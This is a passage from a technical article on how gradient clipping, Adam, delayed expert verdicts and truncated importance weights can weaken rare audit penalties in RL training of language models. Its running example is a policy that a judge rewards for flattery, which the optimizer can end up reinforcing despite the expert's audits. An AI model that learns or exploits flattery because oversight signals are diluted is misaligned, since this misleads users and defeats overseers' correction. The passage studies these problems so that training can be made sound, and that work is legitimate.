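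More recent work seems to weaken the theoretical case for clipping. *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (He, 2025) reports that plain SGD achieves the same optimal rates on convex problems if it stays within a bounded region, so the earlier results may not fully explain why clipping helps. In the experiments in *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2025), clipping reduced the variance at every noise level, but plain SGD sometimes did better, even with the heaviest tails. This may be because the clipped runs used untuned thresholds and took very small steps at first. The case for clipping is stronger with Adam. *Clipping Improves Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm when the Noise Is Heavy-Tailed* (Chezhegov, Klyukin et al., 2024) proves that Adam can converge badly under heavy-tailed noise and that clipping fixes this in a simplified version of Adam.

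### Symmetric and lopsided noise

With symmetric noise, a deviation ξ from the true gradient is exactly as likely as −ξ. Chen and colleagues prove that the average clipped gradient then never points against the true gradient. If the true gradient ∇f is no longer than ¾c, the inner product of the two is at least

‖∇f‖² · P(‖ξ‖ < c/4)

This guarantees progress only if some of the noise is smaller than c/4. In one of their examples, one data point pulls a parameter towards −3 and another pulls it towards 3. With c = 1, the clipped pulls cancel everywhere between −2 and 2, so training can stall anywhere in that range. On real data, they found that gradients became roughly symmetric early in private training, which may be why clipping does little harm there.

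Dividing by p makes the audit noise lopsided. A flattering answer has a true average reward of −0.9, and its sampled reward is 1 above that average in 99% of cases and 99 below it in the other 1%. Clipping keeps most of the frequent small pushes towards flattery but shrinks the rare large pushes against it.

Another example by Chen and colleagues follows the same pattern. Two data points pull a parameter towards −3 and a third pulls it towards 9, so the best value is 1. At that value, clipping at 1 gives all three pulls the same strength, so the two towards −3 move the parameter away from the optimum. Even when noise is lopsided, the clipped average points in a useful direction if every deviation along the true gradient is at least as likely as its opposite. Flattery fails this condition because its common deviation of +1 points against the true gradient.

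Chen and colleagues also show that adding random noise before clipping reduces the bias for any distribution but increases the variance. In the one-output example with c = 1, adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 100 would bring the average push to −0.006, which has the right sign. But the trainer would need about 2.7 million flattering answers to get a standard error a tenth the size of the average push, compared with 12,200 without clipping.

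### The error that a fixed threshold leaves

Koloskova and colleagues drop the symmetry assumption and require only that the noise has a finite variance σ². With a fixed threshold, clipped SGD then reduces the size of the true gradient only to the order of

min(σ, σ²/c)

Smaller steps and longer runs don't remove this error. The proof that no better general guarantee exists uses noise that takes one large value with a small probability and a small value otherwise, as audit noise does. The paper also points out that the bias disappears if the noise has a hard upper limit and the clipping threshold c is above it. Audit noise has such a limit when the expert's verdicts and the length of ∇ log π are bounded, so a safe threshold exists.

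Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026), in *Clipped or Unclipped?*, calculate the exact error for a simple curve and noise with two values. The noise equals a with probability q and −b otherwise, and averages zero. If c lies between b and a, training settles where the true gradient has size

q(a − c) / (1 − q)

instead of zero. With the sign reversed, the noise in the flattery example fits this formula with q = 0.01, a = 99 and b = 1, so the error is (99 − c)/99. At c = 10 it is 0.899, which is almost the whole of the true gradient of 0.9. At c = 50 it is still about 0.5.

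The bias can also keep pushing training in the wrong direction. *Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) proves that some error is unavoidable at any fixed threshold, whatever step sizes the developer chooses in advance. In the paper's example, the true slope is smaller than the clipping bias, so the average clipped gradient points away from the solution everywhere and the expected error grows with the total length of the steps. Flattery at c = 1 is such a case, since more training makes it worse. The paper also shows that the remaining error vanishes if the threshold grows with the planned length of the run. With finite variance, a run four times as long needs a threshold twice as high.

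Stronger assumptions about the noise don't help much with audits. *High-probability convergence of adaptive, proximal, and clipped Adam-type methods* (2026) gives a bound on the bias proportional to c^(1−q), where q is now an exponent for which the noise raised to the power q has a finite average. Audit noise meets this condition for every q, but for flattery the bound is about (99/c)^(q−1), so a higher q tightens it only if c is already above 99.

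### An experiment with large importance weights

Suvorikova and colleagues tested clipping on a problem that also involves dividing by known probabilities. They used records from an online system that had chosen which of 80 items to show each user, and predicted clicks under a policy that shows all items equally often. To correct for the difference between the two policies, they weighted each record by 1/80 divided by the probability with which the system had shown the item. The largest weight was 12,500. They left the weights intact and clipped the gradient at 5, a threshold chosen in separate runs.

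Clipping reduced the 95th-percentile error across repeated runs by 37% at the training length for which the threshold was chosen. It still reduced this error by 21% after 4.2 million samples. After 33.6 million, the error was 89% higher with clipping than without, because the additional samples averaged out the noise but not the bias from clipping.

This supports clipping in short audited runs only if the clipped average has the right sign. In the flattery example at c = 1, that average has the wrong sign from the first update. The click model also had only 36 parameters and learned from fixed records, whereas a language model's outputs change as it learns.

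### Thresholds for language models

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1.0 as the typical threshold and 0.5 as a cautious choice early in reinforcement learning. In supervised training, gradient lengths usually lie between 0.1 and 1.0, so a threshold of 1.0 rarely has any effect. Gradient lengths vary more in reinforcement learning, and according to the guide, one bad batch could produce a gradient 100 times the normal length and destroy the model in a single step. In the batch of 64 above, one correct expert verdict has the same effect on gradient length as such a bad batch, and clipping shortens both gradients in the same way.

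A threshold of 1.0 may be harmless in one program and severe in another, because the length of ∇ log π depends on the model, the response and how the program averages over tokens. A developer can see how strongly the threshold clips by recording gradient lengths before clipping, separately for batches with and without an audited fault.

The guide suggests that if clipping affects more than 20% of steps, the learning rate is probably too high or the batch too small. When the policy in the flattery example flatters half the time, 27% of batches of 64 contain an audited flattering answer. Lowering the learning rate would not make these batches rarer or shrink their gradients, but a larger batch would reduce each audit's share of the gradient.

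GRPO's division by the standard deviation already limits the size of the advantages, so gradient clipping has less to remove. If a developer drops that division to preserve the size of the verdicts, clipping will affect the updates more.

One remedy is to raise c above the longest gradient that audits are likely to produce and lower the learning rate by the same factor. Under plain gradient ascent, the longest possible step is the learning rate times c, so this keeps the same protection against a disastrous update, but it slows learning from ordinary batches. In the batch of 64, raising c from 0.0625 to 3.1 would allow four audited faults without clipping but make learning from the judge 50 times slower. Another option is error feedback, which saves what the clip removes and adds it to later gradients.

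## Adam and other adaptive optimizers

After any clipping, the optimizer uses the gradient to change the parameters. Plain SGD only multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, so it keeps the average direction. Most language model developers instead use Adam or AdamW, a version of Adam that also pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. Both divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Norm clipping biases the gradients that Adam receives, and Adam adds another bias because it divides an audit's gradient by a number that depends on that same gradient.

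### Adam's update

For each parameter θ, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradients g and a running average v of their squares:

mₜ = β₁ · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) · gₜ

vₜ = β₂ · vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) · gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α · mₜ / (√vₜ + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, and ε only prevents division by zero. The average m is called momentum. The weight of an old squared gradient falls by a factor of β₂ at each step, so v mostly reflects the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps. This number of steps can be called the optimizer's memory. With the common default of β₂ = 0.999, the memory is about 1,000 steps. The large models GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were all trained with β₂ = 0.95, as Heilman and Mohanty (2026) note in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*. At that value, the memory is only 20 steps.

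In the flattery example, with batches of 64 that are half flattering, the gradient is +0.025 when the expert audits no flattering answer and −0.76 when the expert audits one. We leave out momentum for now by setting β₁ to 0, and set β₂ to 0.95. After a long stretch without an audited flattering answer, √v is 0.025 and each step has length α. The next audited flattering answer produces a gradient 30 times as large as usual, but it also raises √v to 0.17, so the step away from flattery is only 4.4α. The following steps towards flattery start at 0.15α and grow again as the audit's contribution to v decays.

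A larger penalty would hardly have lengthened the audit's step. Without momentum, a step cannot exceed α/√(1 − β₂), because v is always at least (1 − β₂) · g². The limit is about 4.5α for β₂ = 0.95 and 32α for β₂ = 0.999.

If Adam's memory shrinks to a single step, √v equals the size of the current gradient, and Adam keeps only the gradient's sign. With one output per update, 99 of every 100 flattering answers then move the policy towards flattery by α, and the audited one moves it back by α. If the expert checked every answer, all 100 steps would move the policy away from flattery.

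### A rare large gradient that Adam mishandles

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives a proof of this weakness. It uses a problem with one parameter, x, between −1 and 1. The aim is to minimize a loss, so x moves against the gradient. At each step the gradient is a large number C with probability (1 + δ)/(C + 1), and −1 otherwise. The average gradient is (1 + δ) − 1 = δ, which is positive, so the best value of x is −1.

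Adam's average step has three parts. The first comes from steps on which C appears. These steps move x the right way, but by at most α/√(1 − β₂), and they happen only about once in C steps, so their contribution to the average shrinks like 1/C.

Momentum also carries some of the large gradient into later steps. The ordinary gradients outweigh what is left of C in m after roughly log C steps, so this second part is at most of order (log C)/C.

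The third part comes from the ordinary gradients of −1, which push x the wrong way on almost every step. Their push is proportional to 1/√v. Since C² enters v about once in C steps, v averages about C, and by Jensen's inequality the average push is at least of order 1/√C. For large C this is bigger than the other two parts, so on average x moves away from its best value. At C = 10,000, ignoring constants, the push from the ordinary gradients is 1/100, while the direct effect of the large gradient is 1/10,000.

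The theorem applies to any constant β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the usual settings. For each such pair, there is a C large enough to make Adam fail, even if the learning rate falls as α/√t. In a simulation with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, Reddi and colleagues used a gradient of 1,010 with probability 0.01 and −10 otherwise. The average gradient was +0.2, but Adam moved x to +1, the worst allowed value.

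Their remedy, AMSGrad, replaces v in the divisor with the largest v so far:

v̂ₜ = max(v̂ₜ₋₁, vₜ)

The divisor can no longer shrink between large gradients, so ordinary gradients never regain their full effect. In the simulation, AMSGrad took x to −1. Reddi and colleagues prove that on convex problems, with a learning rate of α/√t and a β₁ that decreases over time, AMSGrad's average loss approaches that of the best fixed x. They also propose keeping Adam's divisor and raising β₂ during training, for instance as 1 − 1/t, which makes v the plain average of all squared gradients so far.

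With audits, AMSGrad's divisor would stop changing once it reached its peak, and from then on it would scale the judge's rewards and the expert's penalties equally. But one mistaken reward of a million would shrink the affected parameters' steps for the rest of the run. Reddi and colleagues found that AMSGrad did better than Adam on two image-classification tasks, but according to Heilman and Mohanty, Adam still seems more widely used.

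### Two results from 2026

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, point out that the counterexample chooses β₁ and β₂ first and then builds a problem to defeat them. Practitioners do the reverse, since they have a problem and tune the optimizer to it. For a fixed dataset split into n mini-batches, Zhang and colleagues prove that ordinary Adam converges if β₁ < √β₂, the learning rate falls as 1/√t, and β₂ is at least

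1 − O((1 − β₁ⁿ)/n⁵)

The required β₂ rises with n, so smaller batches need a longer memory. This guarantee is very demanding in practice. If the constant hidden in the O were 1, a dataset of 100 mini-batches would need a β₂ within 10⁻¹⁰ of 1. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the fifth power is the best possible.

How close Adam gets to a point where the true gradient is zero depends on the noise. If every mini-batch's gradient is zero wherever the true gradient is, Adam converges to such a point exactly. Otherwise it only gets close, and the remaining error shrinks as β₂ approaches 1. Scaled audit rewards generally fall into the second case because they keep the gradient noisy even when its average is zero.

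Zhang and colleagues also identify a region of settings with small β₂ where Adam's parameters can diverge to infinity. This region grows with n and eventually covers every setting. Heilman and Mohanty find gaps in that part of the proof, which seems to need β₁ < √(1 − β₂), but consider them fixable.

Heilman and Mohanty's own counterexample uses slopes no larger than 3 in size, repeating in the order 2 + δ, −1, −1. If δ were zero, the three slopes would cancel, and plain gradient descent would make no progress on average. Adam's divisor is largest just after the big slope, so it shrinks the step from that slope more than the steps from the other two, and x drifts towards +1. A small positive δ makes x = −1 the best value without reversing the drift. Heilman and Mohanty prove that such a δ exists for every β₁ and β₂ from 0 up to but not including 1, with learning rates that fall to zero slowly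 enough. For Adam, they also prove a version with the slopes in random order.

AdamW also fails on the same three slopes, as does Muon, a newer optimizer that works on whole weight matrices. Muon has no v, but it discards the overall size of the momentum. For a single parameter, it follows the sign of m, so the relevant memory is the momentum's, about 1/(1 − β₁) steps.

The two papers are consistent. Zhang and colleagues show that some settings work for each problem in their class, and Heilman and Mohanty show that no single setting works for every problem. A larger β₂ gives Adam a longer memory, so δ must be smaller to mislead it. Calculated from their formulas without momentum, the largest δ that still misleads Adam is about 0.04 for β₂ = 0.95 and 0.00075 for β₂ = 0.999. A developer facing a fixed δ of 0.01 could therefore fix the problem by raising β₂.

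The two results use different standards of success. Heilman and Mohanty require the average loss to approach that of the best fixed choice. Zhang and colleagues accept a point where the true gradient is small, and in the counterexample it is only δ/3 everywhere. Both papers allow a learning rate of α/√t, so falling learning rates do not explain why their results differ.

Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen (2024) prove in *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* that Adam never converges to any point, even on simple quadratic problems, if its learning rate never falls towards zero. Plain SGD doesn't converge under that condition either, so this failure comes from the step sizes and has no special bearing on rare audits.

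In an audited run, unlike in all these settings, the policy generates its own data. As training makes flattery rarer, audited penalties also become rarer, so a β₂ that suits the start of a run may be too small later.

### Counting audits in the optimizer's memory

We can estimate how long the memory needs to be if we ignore momentum, hold the policy fixed, and assume that the audited penalties account for nearly all of v. Let λ be the share of steps whose batch contains an audited fault.

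On a step without one, v shrinks by a factor of β₂, so the multiplier 1/√v grows by a factor of 1/√β₂. Over a long run the average multiplier stays level, so the steps with an audited fault must bring it back down. Balancing the two shows that the average multiplier on an audited fault is

1 − (1 − √β₂)/λ

times the average multiplier on an ordinary gradient. For β₂ near 1 this is about 1 − 1/(2K), where K = λ/(1 − β₂) is the expected number of audited faults within the optimizer's memory. With ten in memory, the expert's penalties lose about 5% of their weight relative to the judge's rewards.

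For small batches, λ is close to N · p · q, the average number of audited faults per batch. The table uses N · p · q/(1 − β₂) throughout, with an audit rate of 1%. Its values are calculated, not measured in experiments.

| Batch size | β₂ | Memory in steps | Audited faults in memory, half of answers flattering | The same, 1% of answers flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 320 | 6.4 |
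| 64 | 0.95 | 20 | 6.4 | 0.13 |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 5,120 | 102 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 20 | 102 | 2.0 |

When half the answers are flattering, all four settings push the policy in the right direction. In the worst setting, with 6.4 audited faults in memory, the expert's penalties lose about 8% of their weight, or slightly more because some batches contain several audited faults.

Small batches combined with a short memory fail once flattery has fallen to 1% of answers, because audited faults are then about 156 steps apart on average. Between faults, v shrinks so much that the judge's small rewards move the policy toward flattery by more than 40α in total, while the audited penalty moves it back by at most 4.5α. Flattery would tend to settle at a few percent of answers instead of disappearing.

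The number of large gradients that must be in memory, K, also depends on how close the judge's reward is in size to the expert's average penalty. In the flattery example the penalty averages ten times the reward, so the average step stays correct until K falls to roughly one half. If the judge gave flattery +0.9 instead of +0.1, K would have to exceed about 5. In the simulation by Reddi and colleagues, the opposing gradients average 10.1 and 9.9, so the same formula requires a K of about 25, but with β₂ = 0.99 and a probability of 0.01, K was one.

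Momentum reduces the loss slightly, because an audit's gradient continues to contribute to updates for several steps while v falls again. Other noisy gradients on the same parameter, including those from audits of unrelated faults, also reduce it by making v less dependent on any single audit. The memory cannot be longer than the number of steps taken so far, so a run of 270 steps with β₂ = 0.999 has a memory of at most 270 steps.

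With a longer memory, v takes longer to fall after gradients become smaller, so steps stay shorter than necessary. Published results on pretraining nevertheless support longer memories for small batches. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments on a 1.2-billion-parameter model in which the best β₂ was 0.999 for batches of 64 and 128, 0.99 for 512 and 1,024, and 0.95 for 2,048 and above.

### Reinforcement learning without Adam

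A developer could also stop using Adam. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained language models by GRPO with four optimizers, including RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. The table gives average scores on six mathematics and science benchmarks, with responses of up to 8K tokens.

| Model | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
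| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

No optimizer was consistently best. The small differences are weak evidence, since RMSProp's lead over AdamW on the largest Qwen model depends on solving six more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. On programming tasks, SGD beat AdamW by more than 8 percentage points when the 1.7-billion-parameter model had one attempt per problem. These results are surprising because SGD usually does badly at training large language models on text.

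Mukherjee and colleagues looked for the reason in Adam's running averages. The values of √v, which Adam uses to scale each parameter's step, varied 22 times as much across parameters in supervised fine-tuning as in reinforcement learning, so per-parameter step sizes had less variation to correct in reinforcement learning. Momentum pointed in almost the same direction as the next gradient in supervised training (cosine similarity 0.997) but was unrelated to it in reinforcement learning (−0.007).

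SGD suits audits because the parameter change is again linear in the gradient. Adding momentum preserves this linearity, although the running average includes gradients from slightly older policies. But SGD lacks Adam's limit on step length. A gradient 30 times as large as usual produces a step 30 times as long, so the learning rate has to be low enough for the large gradients that audits can produce. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SGD needs a much higher learning rate than AdamW, but they tuned it for ordinary automatic rewards, and GRPO's normalization had already made the advantages similar in size. Their experiments show that SGD can train these models, but not how well it works with an occasional penalty of 100.

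Direct evidence on Adam and rare rewards is thin. The PPO experiments with dropped rewards by Romoff and colleagues did not isolate Adam's effect.

### Why Adam helps with rare words

In language modeling, Adam is better than SGD at learning from rare examples. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model to predict the next word. SGD made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam improved on common and rare words alike. The same thing happened with images when they added about 10,000 new classes, with five examples each, to a set of handwritten digits. The new classes made up half the data. Gradient descent learned the ten original classes but almost nothing about the new ones, while Adam learned both.

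Sampling noise doesn't explain the gap, which also appeared when every update used the full dataset. Following only the sign of each gradient worked about as well as Adam, so ignoring gradient size helps here, even though it ruins the audits in the flattery example.

Kunstner and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which every word has its own parameter. Gradient descent scales each parameter's step by the word's frequency. With a learning rate of 1, halving the error takes one step for a word that makes up half the data and about 690 steps for a word that makes up 0.1% of it. Adam divides each step by the size of the gradient, which is proportional to the frequency, so the frequency cancels and both parameters move at the same speed.

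The rare word's gradients are small, but in this model nothing opposes them. Dividing them by their size therefore changes how fast the parameter moves, not its direction. In the flattery example, however, the judge and the expert push the same parameter in opposite directions, and the expert outweighs the judge only because the rare penalty is about a thousand times as large as the usual reward. Dividing each gradient by its size removes that advantage.

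Some audits are more like the rare-word example than the flattery example. If the expert penalizes a fault that the judge ignores, and the parameters involved affect little else, Adam will amplify the expert's signal. It may still shrink the differences between verdicts. In the earlier example of a good answer and a better one, Adam with a very short memory would move the policy equally far in opposite directions for the two audits, so the policy would not learn to prefer the better answer.

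## Expert labels that arrive late

In the calculations so far, the expert's verdict is ready when the trainer updates the model. An automatic test takes seconds, but an expert who reads a long answer closely may take hours or days. The trainer can wait, which leaves expensive hardware idle, or keep training and use the verdict when it arrives. By then the model has changed, and the verdict is about an output from an older policy.

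### Training that doesn't wait

Developers already face a milder version of this problem. In the simplest design, generation and learning alternate, so every update has to wait for the longest response in the batch. In asynchronous training, one group of processors keeps generating responses with a slightly outdated copy of the model while another group updates the current model. An output's staleness is the number of updates between its generation and its use in training.

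In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models on outputs that were one update old. To their knowledge, all published work on reinforcement learning from human feedback was synchronous at the time. Their 2.8-billion-parameter model reached the same quality as in synchronous training 25% faster. They mention that rewards may require human labeling, but their own came from a reward model.

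Expert labels can arrive many training steps late. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an asynchronous system that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 250 steps in 14.8 hours. At that pace, a day is equivalent to about 400 steps, so an expert who took a day would return the verdict after the run had ended. The system's 32-billion-parameter model trained more slowly, and a day's delay would have amounted to about 46 steps.

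### The full probability ratio

Let μ be the policy that produced the output and π the current one. The trainer can correct for the difference by multiplying the late reward by the probability ratio of the whole response, w = π(y | x)/μ(y | x). For one prompt,

E[ w · S · ∇ log π ] = Σ μ · (π/μ) · r · ∇ log π = Σ π · r · ∇ log π

where the sums run over all outputs. The old probabilities cancel, which leaves the policy gradient for the current policy under full checking. This requires that μ could have produced every output that π can produce. It also treats the current parameters as independent of the output. If the trainer has already used that output's judge score, this is only approximately true, though with small steps the error is slight.

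Suppose the policy in the flattery example flattered 5% of the time when it produced the outputs, and the judge's rewards have since raised this to 50%. Each old flattering answer then has a ratio of 10, and an audited one should contribute −1,000. If the trainer leaves out the ratio, the expert's penalty averages −0.1 per current flattering answer instead of −1, and exactly cancels the judge's +0.1. Subtracting a baseline from late rewards without the ratio also changes the average gradient, because ∇ log π averages to zero only over the current policy's own outputs.

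For a language model, w is a product of one ratio per token:

w = Π π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / μ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.5% more probable, w is about 147, and if each has become 0.5% less probable, w is about 0.007. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation τ. Since w has to average 1, its mean square over T tokens is exp(Tτ²). With τ = 0.05, the mean square is 1.3 for a response of 100 tokens, 12 for 1,000 tokens and 22,000 for 4,000.

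This multiplies the noise from the audits. With late verdicts on responses of 1,000 tokens, an accurate average would require about 150,000 flattering answers, up from the earlier figure of 12,200, assuming the ratios are unrelated to the rewards.

*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) tracks this noise through the effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ², which equals the batch size when all the ratios are equal and approaches 1 when one output dominates. In the paper's experiments, it fell sharply just before training collapsed. But it does not account for audits, so a batch of 64 fresh outputs has an effective sample size of 64 even if the expert audited only one of them.

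### Truncated weights

The usual remedy is to cap the weights by replacing w with min(w, c). This introduces a bias, because outputs that have become more than c times as probable count too little. The table continues the example in which flattery has risen from 5% to 50%. Judge scores arrive immediately, on fresh outputs, and only the expert's verdicts are late.

| Limit c on the ratio | Late audited penalty | Expert's average penalty per current flattering answer | Average including the judge's +0.1 |
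|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1,000 | −1 | −0.9 |
| 8 | −800 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| 2 | −200 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 1 | −100 | −0.1 | 0 |

Truncation therefore weakens the expert's influence most on faults that the policy has recently learned, because the probability of those outputs has risen most. Random auditing does not cause this, since the weight min(w, c) does not depend on the coin flip. An expert who checked every output with the same delay would produce the same averages.

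The trainer has to truncate w before dividing by p. Both w and 1/p correct for a probability, so a programmer might combine them into one weight of 10 · 100 = 1,000 and truncate that to 8. The penalty would then be −8, the expert's average contribution −0.008, and the total +0.092, so training would encourage flattery.

### Age limits as hidden selection

A trainer can also exclude outputs beyond a certain age. The rule doesn't depend on the verdict, but if faulty outputs take the expert longer to check, it discards a larger share of their verdicts, and the effective audit rate for those outputs falls below p.

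Let a be the share of audited flattering answers whose verdicts arrive in time. The average reward for flattery, before any change in the policy, is

0.1 + p · a · (−1/p) = 0.1 − a

When every verdict arrives in time, this is −0.9. If the limit drops half of them, it is −0.4, and if it drops more than 90%, training encourages flattery. The correct divisor is p · a, but the developer chooses only p and would have to estimate the share a, which depends on the expert, the workload and the output.

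The same limit can also give similar faults very different average rewards. Suppose the limit is one day and checking times are exponentially distributed. If a fault takes one day to confirm on average, 63% of verdicts arrive in time and its average reward is −0.53. If it takes ten days on average, 9.5% arrive in time and its average reward is +0.005. The policy would learn to avoid the first fault and keep the second, even though the expert penalizes both equally. The end of a training run has the same effect, because verdicts still pending never reach the model.

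Ordinary asynchronous training shows a mild form of this link between age and difficulty. In *DORA* (2026), responses that were one version old had a median length of 1,495 tokens and a pass rate of 55.6%, compared with 1,015 tokens and 58.9% for fresh responses. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap in pass rates was below 0.6 percentage points. *DORA* reasonably presents this as evidence that slight staleness does no harm. But the figures also mean that a trainer that dropped the older responses would have disproportionately dropped attempts at hard problems.

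Some systems filter finished responses by age. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up during generation from what builds up while a response waits for the trainer, and rejects responses on a combined score that counts waiting in full. If a developer counted the expert's checking time as waiting, the filter would first reject the responses whose verdicts took longest.

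Fu and colleagues enforce their limit more safely, without discarding finished responses. Their controller starts no new responses when generation gets too far ahead of training, and the trainer uses the oldest finished responses first. If an expert took days to check responses, though, this rule would halt generation until the verdicts came back.

### How much staleness current methods tolerate

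Noukhovitch and colleagues measured how staleness affects training on a summarization task by generating between 1 and 64 minibatches at a time and then training on them in turn. PPO did about as well with two minibatches as with one, and got steadily worse beyond that. Online DPO, which trains on pairs of responses that a reward model has ranked, was the most robust to staleness and the only method that still learned reasonably well with 64. Staleness also hurt larger policies less.

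PPO has particular trouble with old outputs because its clip may already exclude them at the first update. Fu and colleagues therefore use a "decoupled" objective with three policies. The clip compares the current policy with a recent one, taken just before each training step, so every ratio it limits starts at 1. A separate factor corrects for the difference between the recent policy and the one that produced the output. A late audit penalty therefore always contributes to the first update. However, the factor is applied one token at a time, so it does not fully correct for the difference over a whole response.

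The table shows accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks. With synchronous training it scored 42.0% and 89.2%.

| Maximum staleness in training steps | AIME 2024, ordinary PPO | AIME 2024, decoupled | MATH-500, ordinary PPO | MATH-500, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% | 89.9% | 89.8% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% | 66.9% | 89.5% |
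| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% | 87.8% | 89.2% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| no limit | 34.0% | 36.9% | 87.1% | 88.1% |

Ordinary PPO did worse with a limit of 4 than with no limit, so chance or instability probably accounts for some of the differences. The decoupled objective lost little up to 8 steps, which take about half an hour at the speed of the 14.8-hour run.

Later methods reportedly tolerate much older data. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found that GRPO's accuracy fell as its data aged from 32 to 256 updates. Without the clip, training on data 256 updates old at first did much better, sometimes as well as training on fresh data, but then collapsed. The paper's method, M2PO, leaves out only the tokens with the most extreme ratios, and it matched training on fresh data even when its data was 256 updates old. M2PO chooses those tokens partly by the sign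 of the advantage. An audit can turn a flattering answer's advantage from positive to negative, so the random choice of whether to audit would affect which tokens M2PO leaves out.

Huang and colleagues found that truncating the whole-response ratio at c = 8 postponed collapse longer than the other clipping and masking methods they tried. With truncation alone, though, a 7-billion-parameter model still collapsed on mathematics problems with outputs up to 10 steps old. They added two controls, a learning rate that falls with the effective sample size and a baseline that minimizes the variance of the weighted gradient. With both, the model scored 71.6% on MATH-500 using 31% less GPU time than synchronous training, which scored 72.0%. Training stayed stable with outputs up to 128 steps old.

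These two controls suit random audits better than M2PO's mask does. The learning rate depends on the probability ratios, not the rewards. The baseline is a weighted average of the batch's rewards, and the coin flips do not affect the weights. The gradient estimate for given outputs is therefore linear in the rewards, so until AdamW processes the gradient, random audits give the same average as full checking.

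Counting updates is a poor way to compare staleness, because the learning rate determines how far the policy moves in each update. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and refreshed the generating copy every 8, 16 or 32 updates. In the main experiments, training was stable when the interval times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval roughly halved the highest safe learning rate. If this held for an interval of 1,000 updates, the learning rate would have to be around 3 × 10⁻⁹, about 30 times lower than at 32. That extrapolates far beyond the tested intervals, and the experiments used GRPO without any correction for staleness.

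A lower learning rate can delay the collapse without preventing it. In the reported experiments, unstable runs failed after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷, and some improved before they failed. A short pilot with late verdicts could therefore appear stable at settings that would make a longer run collapse.

Other results suggest that old data keep some value but don't replace new data. In the 4,096-update runs reported in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), average accuracy on five benchmarks was 48.0% when the model generated new responses every 1,024 updates and 45.7% when it trained on its first set throughout. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), raising the number of updates per batch from 4 to 16 lowered average accuracy for GRPO, DAPO and GSPO.

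All these experiments used automatic rewards. Zheng and colleagues mention delays of minutes to hours in realistic tasks, mostly from generating long responses and running programs. No experiment tested expert labels that take days to arrive, cover only 1% of outputs and are given 100 times the weight.

### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Even a fresh output can need a correction, because developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the two programs can assign quite different probabilities to the same token with identical model parameters. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. The researchers correct for this mismatch with truncated weights. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a workshop paper on the same work, reports that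 these weights stabilize training even when the generating program uses a heavily compressed copy of the model.

Later studies agree that the mismatch matters but differ on how well truncation works. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared ordinary training with a system that removes the mismatch, and found that the mismatch alone could destabilize training. Carefully combined corrections came close to the mismatch-free system. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), truncating or discarding extreme weights sometimes only postponed a collapse. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that unusually large ratios are common in mixture-of-experts models. It recommends a limit that tightens as the model becomes more confident of a token, and reports that limiting small ratios as well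 lowered accuracy.

When a verdict arrives late, the denominator of w has to come from the program that generated the output. The verl library keeps that program's policy separate from the recent policy used for clipping, and its documentation gives software differences and old checkpoints as two of the reasons. A developer can store the generating program's token probabilities with each audited output until the verdict arrives. Recomputing them later with the training program could make w very inaccurate, because an error of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, changes the ratio for a 1,000-token response by a factor of 2.7.

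## Policies that commit before enough audits arrive

The expectation argument applies to one update at a fixed policy, but each update changes which outputs the expert can audit next. Every update can therefore be correct on average while most training runs end with the wrong policy. This can happen even in plain REINFORCE, without clipping, normalization or adaptive step sizes.

### Early luck with two answers

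This example again uses a good answer worth +1 and a better one worth +2, with no judge score, an audit rate of 1%, a step size of 0.1 and one output per update. This time the policy starts by giving the better answer only 10% of the time. Unaudited outputs receive a reward of 0, so the policy doesn't change until the first audit.

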